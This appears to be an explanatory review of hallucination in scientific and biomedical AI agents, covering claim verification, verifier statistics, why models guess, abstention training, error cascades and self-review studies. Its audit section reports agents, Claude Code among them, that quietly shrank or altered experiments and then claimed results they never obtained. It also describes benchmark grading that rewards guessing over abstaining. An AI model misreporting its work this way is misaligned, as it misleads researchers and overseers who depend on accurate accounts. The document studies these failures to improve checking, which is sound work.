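# Hallucination in scientific and biomedical AI agents: self-review, checking against databases, and what small expert audits can show

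## What counts as a hallucination in a research agent's report

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large collections of text to predict which words come next. It writes by repeating that prediction. A hallucination is a plausible statement by such a model that is false or unsupported by any source. In biology and medicine, the statement may be about what a gene does, what an experiment found or which paper reported it. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) warn in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, that such errors can pass through systematic reviews and clinical guidelines into patient care.

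A research agent connects a language model to tools such as databases, web search and program code. The model plans the steps, calls the tools and writes up the result. Sharpton and colleagues require only that the model act over several steps without a person approving each one. *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, a survey of 115 studies by Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), also requires planning and adjustment to intermediate results, which excludes systems that fetch documents once and then answer. The main concern for a checker is that an agent's final text rests on many earlier steps, which perhaps nobody has read.

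### One gene list, many claims

Suppose a biologist has a list of six genes that are unusually active in a tumour: ERBB2, ERBB4, FGFR2, FGFR4, HRAS and KRAS. (The list comes from *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent that checks its gene summaries against databases.) She asks an agent what the genes have in common. The agent answers that all six take part in receptor tyrosine kinase signalling, which carries growth signals from a cell's surface to its interior. It adds several paragraphs of explanation.

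The checker first splits the agent's output into claims, each a single statement that can be checked, such as "KRAS takes part in receptor tyrosine kinase signalling". How the checker splits the text affects the error rate. The agent's opening sentence, which covers six genes, can count as one claim or as six. If it is wrong about one gene, the error rate is one in one by the first count and one in six by the second.

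Hedges raise a similar problem. *Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCHEMA, a framework for evaluating biomedical agents. In SCHEMA, a language model extracts the agent's claims and removes the hedges. "FGFR4 may contribute to this process" becomes "FGFR4 contributes to this process", so the check applies to a stronger claim than the agent wrote.

### Four faults that look alike

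One sentence in the agent's report reads "HRAS is a receptor tyrosine kinase". This is false because HRAS is a GTPase, an enzyme that works inside the cell. A specialist in the pathway would notice the error at once, but many false statements are harder to spot. The Gene Ontology is a public database in which specialist curators record the functions of genes under standard terms. Its maintainers took part in a test in which language models drafted definitions for new terms. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that some drafts were plausible but subtly wrong, and that only the more expert curators noticed.

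The agent also writes that a mouse study confirmed the shared role of the six genes, and supplies authors, a journal and a year, but no one ever did such a study. This is a fabrication, a hallucination about a paper, experiment or result that never existed. Reporting the result of a statistical test that the agent never ran is also a fabrication.

Further down, the agent supports a claim about ERBB4 with a real paper that deals only with FGFR2. This is a misattribution, in which a real paper or value is cited for something it does not support. The claim about ERBB4 may be true, but a reader who follows the link finds a genuine article and has to read it to discover the error. An agent makes the same kind of error when it copies a real value from one experiment into its account of another. Fabrication and misattribution can also occur together. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026),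 a study of 100 invented citations in papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, found that 29% of the citations had working links to unrelated papers.

Finally, the agent mentions another process in which KRAS takes part. The statement is true and is supported by a paper that appeared last month, but the checker's database has no entry for it yet. The fault is a mismatch between the claim and the source used to check it. The sentence is not a hallucination, because support exists elsewhere, but a search of that one database returns nothing, just as it would for an invented claim.

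### Supported, refuted, unverifiable

The verifier is the automated component that compares claims with evidence, and the verdict is the label it gives each claim. "Supported" means that the evidence backs the claim, "refuted" means that the evidence contradicts it, and "unverifiable" means that the evidence consulted does not settle the matter. Feng and colleagues use these three labels. Other systems' labels differ slightly. GeneAgent's include "partially supported", and *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) sorts health claims into supported, contradicted and unaddressed, where "unaddressed" covers both evidence that does not mention the claim and evidence that is insufficient to judge it.

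An unverifiable claim is not necessarily false. In the Gene Ontology, for example, the basic unit is the annotation, which links the product of one gene to one term. According to *Introduction to GO annotations*, the database follows an open-world model, in which a missing annotation does not imply that the gene lacks the function. To record that a gene product lacks a function, curators have to add an explicit NOT statement. They do so only where a user might otherwise expect the function and where an experiment or the gene's sequence shows that it is absent; an inconclusive experiment is not enough. A reviewer can therefore refute a claim with a NOT statement, but not with an empty search result.

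The search finds nothing for a true claim more often when the database is less complete. Aleksander and colleagues report that a reviewed set of human annotations covers 84% of protein-coding genes, but that only 47% have annotations for all three aspects the ontology describes (what the gene product does, where it does it, and in which larger process). Annotations with experimental support rose from 996,903 in November 2022 to 1,135,364 in July 2025, so some claims that were unverifiable at the first date had become supported by the second.

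The verifier's search also has to account for the hierarchy of terms in the Gene Ontology. An annotation to a narrow term implies the broader terms above it, while a NOT annotation to a broad term also rules out the narrower terms below it. For example, a protein without kinase activity lacks every specific kind of kinase activity. A verifier that looks only for an exact match will miss both inferences and return "unverifiable" even when the answer follows from the database. Where experiments conflict, curators may record both a positive and a NOT annotation for the same gene and term, and a single verdict then hides the conflict.

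Researchers who predict gene functions by computer met this problem before language models arrived. *Phylogenetic Profiling* points out that counting every prediction absent from the reference set as an error biases the results, because the reference set may be incomplete. The same bias arises when checking an agent's claims, and it is worst for recent findings and little-studied genes, where an agent is most useful.

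Treating "unverifiable" as harmless would be just as wrong. No record contradicts an experiment that never took place, so an invented finding about an obscure gene can easily receive this verdict. Checking such a claim requires another source or someone who knows the field. SCHEMA scores a supported claim 0, an unverifiable one 0.5 and a refuted one 1. Before the framework's further weighting, two true but unlisted claims therefore add as much to an agent's score as one refuted claim. A single score is convenient for ranking agents, but three separate counts are more useful to someone deciding which sentences to trust.

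### Why published rates do not add up

Studies count different things as hallucinations, so a reader can't simply look up how often agents hallucinate and plan the checking from there. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers on text models from five leading conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. The word meant a confident or plausible error in 35% of them, any factual error in 40%, a departure from the supplied source in 21%, and an inconsistency within one response in 4%.

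The number of hallucinations in the gene list depends on which of these definitions is used. "I am not sure, but HRAS may be a receptor" is a factual error but not a confident one. The true sentence about KRAS is not a factual error, but it departs from its source if the agent was told to use only the database records. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, because an admission of doubt at least gives the reader a cue to check. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, and 4 said that their own work had done so. The disagreement extends beyond these conferences. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage.

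Published figures differ widely even for invented references, although a paper either exists or does not. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* classed 66% of its citations as total fabrications, but it looked only at citations already known to be hallucinated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) arrived at 6.0% of the citations it could not match to a bibliographic database, and 58.3% of these unmatched citations were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for a match. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative record fits all its essential details (title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year). Read literally, that includes a real paper cited with the wrong year.

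Medicine has the same difficulty and less evidence. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject. Heydari and Alavi searched four databases for English-language sources from January 2018 to July 2026, found 2,051 records and kept 21. Only 5 of these were empirical studies; the other 16 were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces. So few qualified partly because the review excluded work outside medicine.

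Heydari and Alavi did not pool the results, because the sources differed in design, model, setting, outcome and definition. For example, three of the empirical studies measured such different things that averaging their figures would be meaningless. One reported that a urology system with access to retrieved documents gave better answers than the plain model in 88.5% of cases. Another reported that 75% of the models tested on pharmacy problems overlooked contraindications, and a third that using a language model as a judge cut hallucinations by 70%.

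### Three numbers for judging a verifier

The figures that describe a verifier need similar care. Suppose an agent's output contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A verifier might flag 40 of the false claims, but also 48 of the 950 true ones.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags the claim as false | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Verifier accepts the claim | 10 | 902 | 912 |
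| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 40 of 88 (45%). Recall is the share of false claims that the verifier flags, here 40 of 50 (80%). The miss rate is the share of accepted claims that are false, here 10 of 912 (about 1.1%). Some authors use "miss rate" for the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, which would be 20% here, so a reported miss rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

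More than half of the flags are false alarms, although the verifier is right about 95% of the true claims. The reason is that true claims are so numerous. A false-alarm rate of 5% among 950 true claims produces 48 wrong flags, more than the 40 correct flags that a recall of 80% can produce from 50 false claims. If *b* is the share of claims that are false, *r* the recall and *f* the share of true claims wrongly flagged, then

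precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the same verifier checks a worse agent, with 200 false claims in 1,000, it catches 160 and raises about 40 false alarms, so its precision rises to 80%. With a better agent that makes only 10 false claims in 1,000, it catches 8 and raises about 50 false alarms, for a precision of 14%. The verifier is the same in all three cases, so precision measured on a test set full of planted errors is a poor guide to what share of its flags will be correct in a laboratory's ordinary use.

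The miss rate makes the verifier look better than it is for the same reason. Without a verifier, 5% of the claims in the table would be false, so the verifier lowers the rate from 5% to 1.1%. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The verifier judges 942 of the 1,000 claims correctly, but a verifier that accepted every claim would judge 950 correctly while catching no false ones.

The table has no row for "unverifiable", and studies differ in where they put such claims. Suppose the verifier could not settle 100 of the 902 true claims in the "accepts" row. If a study counts them as flagged, precision drops from 45% to 21%, because only 40 of the 188 flagged claims are false. Filling in the table also requires knowing which 50 claims are false, which in practice people have to find out.

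The model usually reviews its own draft first. A verifier then compares the claims with databases and retrieved papers. The verifier also makes mistakes, so its verdicts need checking too. References and reported numbers have to be traced to their sources. Finally, experts review a sample of the claims, including some that the verifier accepted.

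## Why language models and the agents built on them state false things

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then adjust it in post-training so that it answers questions, follows instructions and makes fewer known mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads to false statements even when every training document is correct. They also argue that many of these errors survive post-training because the usual tests reward right answers and give nothing for "I don't know". A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under a new title. An agent built on a language model has both problems. It also builds later steps on earlier ones and runs experiments that may not go as planned.

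### A test that any base model can take

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A birthday can't be inferred from other facts about a person, so a model can only guess or abstain if the date wasn't in its training data.

To explain why base models guess, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to label plausible statements as valid or as errors. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are random errors. Any base model can do this task because it gives every statement a probability. It can label a statement valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise.

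A model that labels many items wrongly must also write many errors. The exact result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that the base model writes an error;
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model labels wrongly;
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of errors;
- δ measures how badly the model is calibrated at the cut-off. Take all statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between the total probability they have under the model and the total probability they have in the training text.

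The model mislabels some errors as valid. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts a tenth of all errors must write one of them more than 10% of the time. The model also rejects some valid statements. Suppose that these make up 20% of the training text. If δ is zero, the model also places 20% of its probability on statements below the cut-off. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. With both kinds of mistake, the model mislabels 15% of the test items, since half the items are errors and half are valid statements. If there is one valid statement for every 100 errors, it must write errors at least 29% of the time.

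Real training data contains mistakes, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher than the bound. The bound is informative only when errors far outnumber valid statements, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. For a yes-or-no question, the term |V|/|E| equals 1, which makes the bound uninformative, so Kalai and colleagues cover such questions with a separate theorem.

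The bound also requires δ to be small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that occurs. If the statements above the cut-off had too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor would reduce the penalty, so further training would tend to make that correction. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 shows this pattern on multiple-choice questions. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

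A badly calibrated model can have an error rate below the bound. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines all others. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. Their result applies to base models that fit their training text well, whatever the architecture.

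### Facts that appear only once

If no pattern in the data predicts a fact, a model can learn it only from training text that states it. Alan Turing estimated the probability that the next observation will be new as roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. Their singleton rate is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

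Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of the gene-function statements in a training collection concern genes with a single paper each, and that no other document repeats those findings. A base model asked about genes in the same proportions as the text mentions them should then state a false function at least about 20% of the time. These errors may concern genes other than the single-paper ones. The number of single-paper genes is a guide to how many genes the collection leaves out entirely, and the model has no information about those.

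The guarantee is weaker for small collections. The full theorem subtracts several corrections from the singleton rate, and one of them is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, this correction is about 1.5 percentage points. With 1 million, roughly the number of experimentally supported annotations in the Gene Ontology, it is about 12 points, so the guaranteed minimum in the illustration drops from 20% to roughly 8%.

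Gene functions also fit the theorem less well than birthdays do. The theorem assumes that each correct answer is a random choice from a set of candidates, independent of the other answers. But related genes often have related functions, so a model that has read a lot about ERBB2 can make a good guess about ERBB4. Details such as a paper's identifier, the number of mice in an experiment or the third author's name fit the assumption much better. On this account, a checker should expect more errors in such details than in statements about the functions of a well-studied gene family.

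Language models can make errors even when they have all the information they need. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question is hard for the model because it receives words in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word and counted correctly. A better model can remove errors of this kind, but when a fact is absent from the training data, the model has to look it up or abstain.

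### Why later training leaves errors in place

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the limited progress in doing so. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing. For example, two models might both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. The guessing model scores 76 and the abstaining model 70, even though guessing also produced 24 false statements. Developers who choose between the two by score will keep the model that guesses.

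Kalai and colleagues examined the grading rules of ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repair). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will have little effect as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

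Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers together with a stated confidence threshold. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at *t* = 0.75 it is 3 points, and at *t* = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its own formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain. Under this rule the guessing model above scores 76 − 72 = 4, against 70 for the model that abstained.

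Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before it answers, because different users need different levels of caution. A hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to suit it. If the confidence threshold is stated, a single model can adjust its behaviour and do well at every threshold.

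Access to a search engine reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. The proposed rule also fits a single question better than a research report. Kalai and colleagues' mathematical analysis counts a response containing any falsehood as one error, though they acknowledge that it would be natural to consider degrees of error for longer texts. For an agent's report with 50 claims, a grader would have to apply the penalty claim by claim, which requires knowing which claims are false.

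### Tests of the explanation

The survey of benchmarks establishes that an incentive to guess exists, but it cannot show how much of the hallucination in finished models that incentive causes. Measuring this requires changing the reward and observing the effect. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, training two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams with "I don't know" as an additional option. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, while the reward for abstaining varied from run to run.

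| Model | Reward for "I don't know" | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | before training, no such option | 67.5 | 32.5 | – |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.25 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | before training, no such option | 46.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
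| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Rewarding abstention clearly changes how often the models guess, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, but it also reduces correct answers. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 22 percentage points and its correct answers by almost 20. The model abstained on 41% of the questions and answered 10% wrong. Abstaining on the same share at random would have left about 19% wrong, so the model did tend to skip questions it would have got wrong, but it selected them crudely.

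Granite learned to abstain on every question because of how the reward was set. With 0.3 points for abstaining, answering had the higher expected reward only above 65% confidence. Granite was right on about 47% of the questions. A model with that accuracy that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones gets the highest expected reward by never answering. A penalty for wrong answers helps only to the extent that the model can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

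Open-ended questions are closer to a research agent's work, and on these the reward alone did not teach the model to abstain. Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of mathematics problems before the training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and afterwards it abstained on none. Jha and colleagues then added a training step before the reward, using examples in which "I don't know" replaced a randomly chosen 30% of the answers. With this step, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and correct ones from 46% to 35%. The test sets had only about 100 questions each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

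Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside models for the point where they commit to answering or abstaining. Just before writing the first word of its response, a model scores every possible next word. The researchers subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", from the highest score among all other words. A positive difference indicates that the model will answer. The sign of the difference matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

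The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. On average, the difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma model. Yet it was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. The models therefore contained some information about whether a question could be answered, even in many cases where they answered an unanswerable one.

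To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of a model. They trained the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them all. Most gates followed the pressure. A gate that stayed closed against pressure to open marked a component that promotes abstention, and one that stayed open against pressure to close marked a component that promotes answering. Together, these made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components and are the "circuit" of the title.

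The components that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers of the network than those that promote abstention. By the time the abstaining components act, the push towards an answer is often too strong for them to overcome. Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase did not stop the unsupported answers. A small separate classifier, which used the circuit's activity to decide whether the model should answer, did better and raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%. The gain shrank to about 7 points on average on two sets of questions that the classifier had not seen in training. The same method worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

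These results support part of the explanation. If a model has usable signs that it should abstain but answers anyway, the fault lies partly in how it uses those signs. But the study examined only post-trained models, so it cannot show whether right-or-wrong grading caused the imbalance. The models also declined nearly a third of the questions they could have answered, which fits poorly with Kalai and colleagues' claim that models are always in "test-taking" mode. The study deals only with unanswerable questions, and false answers to answerable ones, such as the wrong function for a well-described gene, may arise differently.

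These percentages don't measure how often the strongest models of October 2026 hallucinate. The birthday and dissertation questions that Kalai and colleagues put to chatbots date from May 2025, and the models in the other two studies are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in which leading models also failed to abstain reliably and neither greater size nor longer reasoning fixed the problem. To compare a newer figure with an older one, a reader has to check whether both tests allowed web search and how each counted "I don't know". In the dissertation test, for example, no model searched the web, and all three got both the title and the year wrong.

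### Early errors that later steps build on

Even a low error rate per step adds up over an agent's many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 82%. At 95% per step, it is 36%.

Errors in an agent's work are usually not independent, because each step relies on the earlier ones. Suppose the agent with the six-gene list decides early on that HRAS is a receptor tyrosine kinase. It may then search for drugs that block such receptors, find real papers about them and suggest testing them against HRAS. The suggestion would rest on a false premise even if every citation were accurate.

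Feng and colleagues, whose SCHEMA framework supplied the three verdicts in the previous section, tried to measure how often a false claim in the middle of a run causes the wrong final answer. They gave an agent based on the model Intern-S1-Pro 346 questions about proteins, and it failed on 141. For each failed run, a second model extracted the agent's claims and compared them with literature and web sources. A third model corrected a refuted claim and left the rest of the text unchanged. The agent then resumed from that point, keeping everything before it the same. If the agent now reached the right answer, Feng and colleagues counted the false claim as the cause of the failure. If it did not, the system tried other claims until it ran out of attempts.

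Correcting claims repaired 65 of the 141 failures (46.1%). Most failures were wrong answers, and most of those came from what Feng and colleagues call mapping errors, in which the agent found the right evidence but did not connect it correctly to the answer. Corrections repaired 33 of 68 mapping errors (48.5%) and 13 of 36 failures in which the agent had a fact wrong (36.1%). They also repaired 12 of 29 failures in which the agent got stuck repeating tool calls.

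Feng and colleagues conclude that a false fact is the hardest kind of error to undo, because later steps build on it and amplify it. Their samples of 68 and 36 cases are too small to establish this, since a gap of 12 percentage points could easily arise by chance.

The repair rate is also hard to interpret. Under the instructions printed in the paper, the editing model must write a short passage in the agent's own voice that, besides correcting the claim, admits the earlier inference lacked support and invites a fresh look at the options. That invitation alone might lead an agent to change its answer. The rerun also involves chance, and repeated attempts give the agent more opportunities to pick the right option. Some of the 65 repairs may therefore owe little to the corrected claim. Conversely, a false claim may have caused some of the failures that the edit did not fix.

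Feng and colleagues trace 67% of the failures in their study to flawed knowledge of the subject, and most of the rest to workflow problems such as reasoning that breaks off. Enzymes and catalysis accounted for nearly half of the 248 false concepts. Errors on these common topics could often be repaired, but errors on rare concepts almost never could. This agrees with what Kalai and colleagues predict for facts that seldom appear in training, although the support is weak because each rare concept had only a handful of cases.

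In a larger test, Feng and colleagues ran ten models as agents on 800 questions about proteins and 495 about disease pathways. All had the same search tools and a limit of 12 turns per question. The models included GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are recent but smaller or older than the leading systems of autumn 2026. On the protein questions, accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% and the raw hallucination rate from 5.0% to 13.2%. On the disease questions, the hallucination rate ranged from 0.9% to 12.5%. The models ranked differently on the two sets, which suggests that a model's hallucination rate in one branch of biology poorly predicts its rate in another. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, had the lowest rate on the disease questions, at 0.9%, but a rate of 5.6% on the protein questions.

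Accuracy and hallucination were only weakly related. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 59% of the protein questions correctly, but DeepSeek scored 0.36 for the severity of its false claims and GPT scored 0.27. This score gives more weight to claims about concepts with many links to others, on the assumption that such errors spread further. Feng and colleagues infer that models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. But by default, their software scores severity only for runs that ended in a wrong answer. If the published figures use that setting, they measure the severity of false claims in failed runs and are not direct evidence about the reasoning behind correct answers. The verdicts also come from a language model, and experts have not checked them on a large scale.

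Feng and colleagues sorted the protein questions by how well the concepts in them matched their map of published findings. Six of the ten models were less accurate on questions with a weak match than on those with a strong match or no match at all. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy fell from 63% on strongly matched questions to 16% on weakly matched ones. Feng and colleagues suspect that fragments of relevant evidence make an agent overconfident. The groups may also differ in difficulty, since the questions were not assigned to them at random.

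### Experiments that shrink without notice

Agents that run code can make errors that checking individual facts would miss. An agent may propose one experiment, run a smaller or different one, and then write up the one it proposed. It may also report an ablation study that it never ran, or take a number from the wrong run. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, audited 30 attempts to reproduce well-known machine-learning studies for this kind of error.

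The ABE-Ralph system begins each attempt to reproduce a study with a written contract, which lists the original study's claims, data, comparison methods, essential components and expected results, and sets limits on time and computing power. An agent then finds the data and code, does a short trial run, runs the main experiment and writes a report. Afterwards, the system compares the numbers with the contract, has a language model review the report against the study's claims, and searches the code for the essential components.

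93% of the runs executed robustly by the system's own measure, but only 13 of the 30 passed all the checks. The other 17 had 33 faults in total.

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment incomplete | 16 | A study of image generation finished 4 of 12 planned conditions |
| Procedure changed without notice | 6 | The agent trained a text-summarising model from scratch for three rounds instead of loading the pretrained version |
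| Central method or comparison missing or replaced | 5 | The agent never ran the older method, so the original study's claim of a gain in speed over it went untested |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | An image model that needs large amounts of training data lost to simpler ones |
| Results under an unexpected name | 2 | A results file used "acc" where the checker looked for "accuracy" |

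The most serious case involved PPO, a method for training software to control moving bodies by trial and error. The original study tested it on simulated walking and running. All nine of the agent's runs on continuous-control tasks like these crashed. The agent completed only CartPole, a simple balancing task with two possible moves, but its report claimed success at continuous control. No experiment supported that main conclusion, even if every number in the report was genuine.

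Small-scale experiments can mislead in a less obvious way. The Vision Transformer, an image classifier, gets its advantage from pretraining on very large collections. When the agent trained it from scratch on a small one, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points and older networks outperformed it. The result is correct for that run but wrong as a verdict on the original study, because the agent had left out the large-scale pretraining on which the study's claim depended. The agent's test of U-Net, a method for outlining structures in biomedical images, had a similar problem. With few training images, a shallower version beat the full one, and the agent never ran a key biomedical benchmark.

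The 17 faulty runs in 30 may include some that were not hallucinations. A wrong field name is a formatting error, not a false claim about science, and an incomplete experiment is a hallucination only if the report presents it as complete. Excluding runs with only these two faults leaves 12 of 30 (40%), in which the agent changed the procedure, lost a central part of the method or reached a reversed conclusion. Computing limits also contributed. The one contract that Yu and colleagues print in full allows a laptop graphics card and 18 hours of computing, and an agent with more resources would presumably leave less unfinished.

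The labels are less reliable than the individual cases. Yu and colleagues' software assigns fault types by searching for phrases such as "from scratch" or "never started", so the counts depend partly on wording. The paper also gives two different accounts of one run involving a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. In one, the agent replaced the text generator with a simple lookup; in the other, the generator answered from memory when retrieval failed. Because ABE-Ralph both guided and judged the runs, the audit has no independent count of the faults its checks missed.

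Claude Code, a commercial programming agent, took similar shortcuts when Yu and colleagues gave it instructions equivalent to the contracts. According to its logs, it often skipped parts of a network or lowered image resolution so that the program would finish. It scored 51.0 out of 100 on their combined measure of design, reliability, rigour and completeness, against 58.8 for ABE-Ralph. Removing the comparison of numbers from Yu and colleagues' own system lowered its average score by only 0.7 points, from 44.2, while removing the review of the report against the study's claims lowered it by 5.5. Comparing the numbers with the expected ones exposed few of the shortcuts because the agents could produce plausible numbers without running the intended experiment.

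## Asking the model to review its own output

The easiest way to check a draft is to ask the model that wrote it to find mistakes, which requires no database, papers or expert. The small models that Nguyen and colleagues examined often contained signs that a question had no answer even while they answered it, so a review might use those signs. But a fact that was missing from the training data is still missing when the model rereads its draft. Self-review can therefore catch only errors on which the model has better information than the draft shows, and the methods below differ mainly in how they try to retrieve that information.

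### Critique and revision

The simplest method uses three prompts. The user asks a question, asks the model to review its answer and report any problems, and then repeats the question with the review available to the model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, without giving the models any hint about whether their first answers were right.

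| Model | Test | First answer (% correct) | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Everyday knowledge | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
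| Llama-2 | Mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 | Everyday knowledge | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No model improved on either test. Some of the losses are small. GPT-4-Turbo's final loss in mathematics was three questions out of 200, the number that every model except GPT-3.5 answered on each test. Llama-2's losses are far too large to be chance. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer in mathematics, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, asking a model to look for problems may also have nudged it towards another plausible option, but rewording the request did not help.

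Huang and colleagues traced the gains from self-correction reported in earlier studies to the way the tests were set up. Some systems had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. GPT-3.5's score on everyday knowledge rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with that help, but a user who already has the correct answers doesn't need the review. In a test of writing under constraints, the review prompt had explained the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the explanation in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and the review lowered the score to 75.1.

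A third source of apparent gains is the number of attempts. In a "debate", several copies of a model criticise each other's answers and then revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems, against 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate used nine responses per problem, and a majority vote among nine independent responses solved 88.2%.

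These models are long out of date, and later work is more favourable. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the written reasoning of a range of openly available models and let them continue. The models, even those without special training in long reasoning, often corrected the error within the same response, sometimes explicitly and sometimes by continuing as if it weren't there. Silver and colleagues suggest that newer "reasoning" models amplify an ability that was already present.

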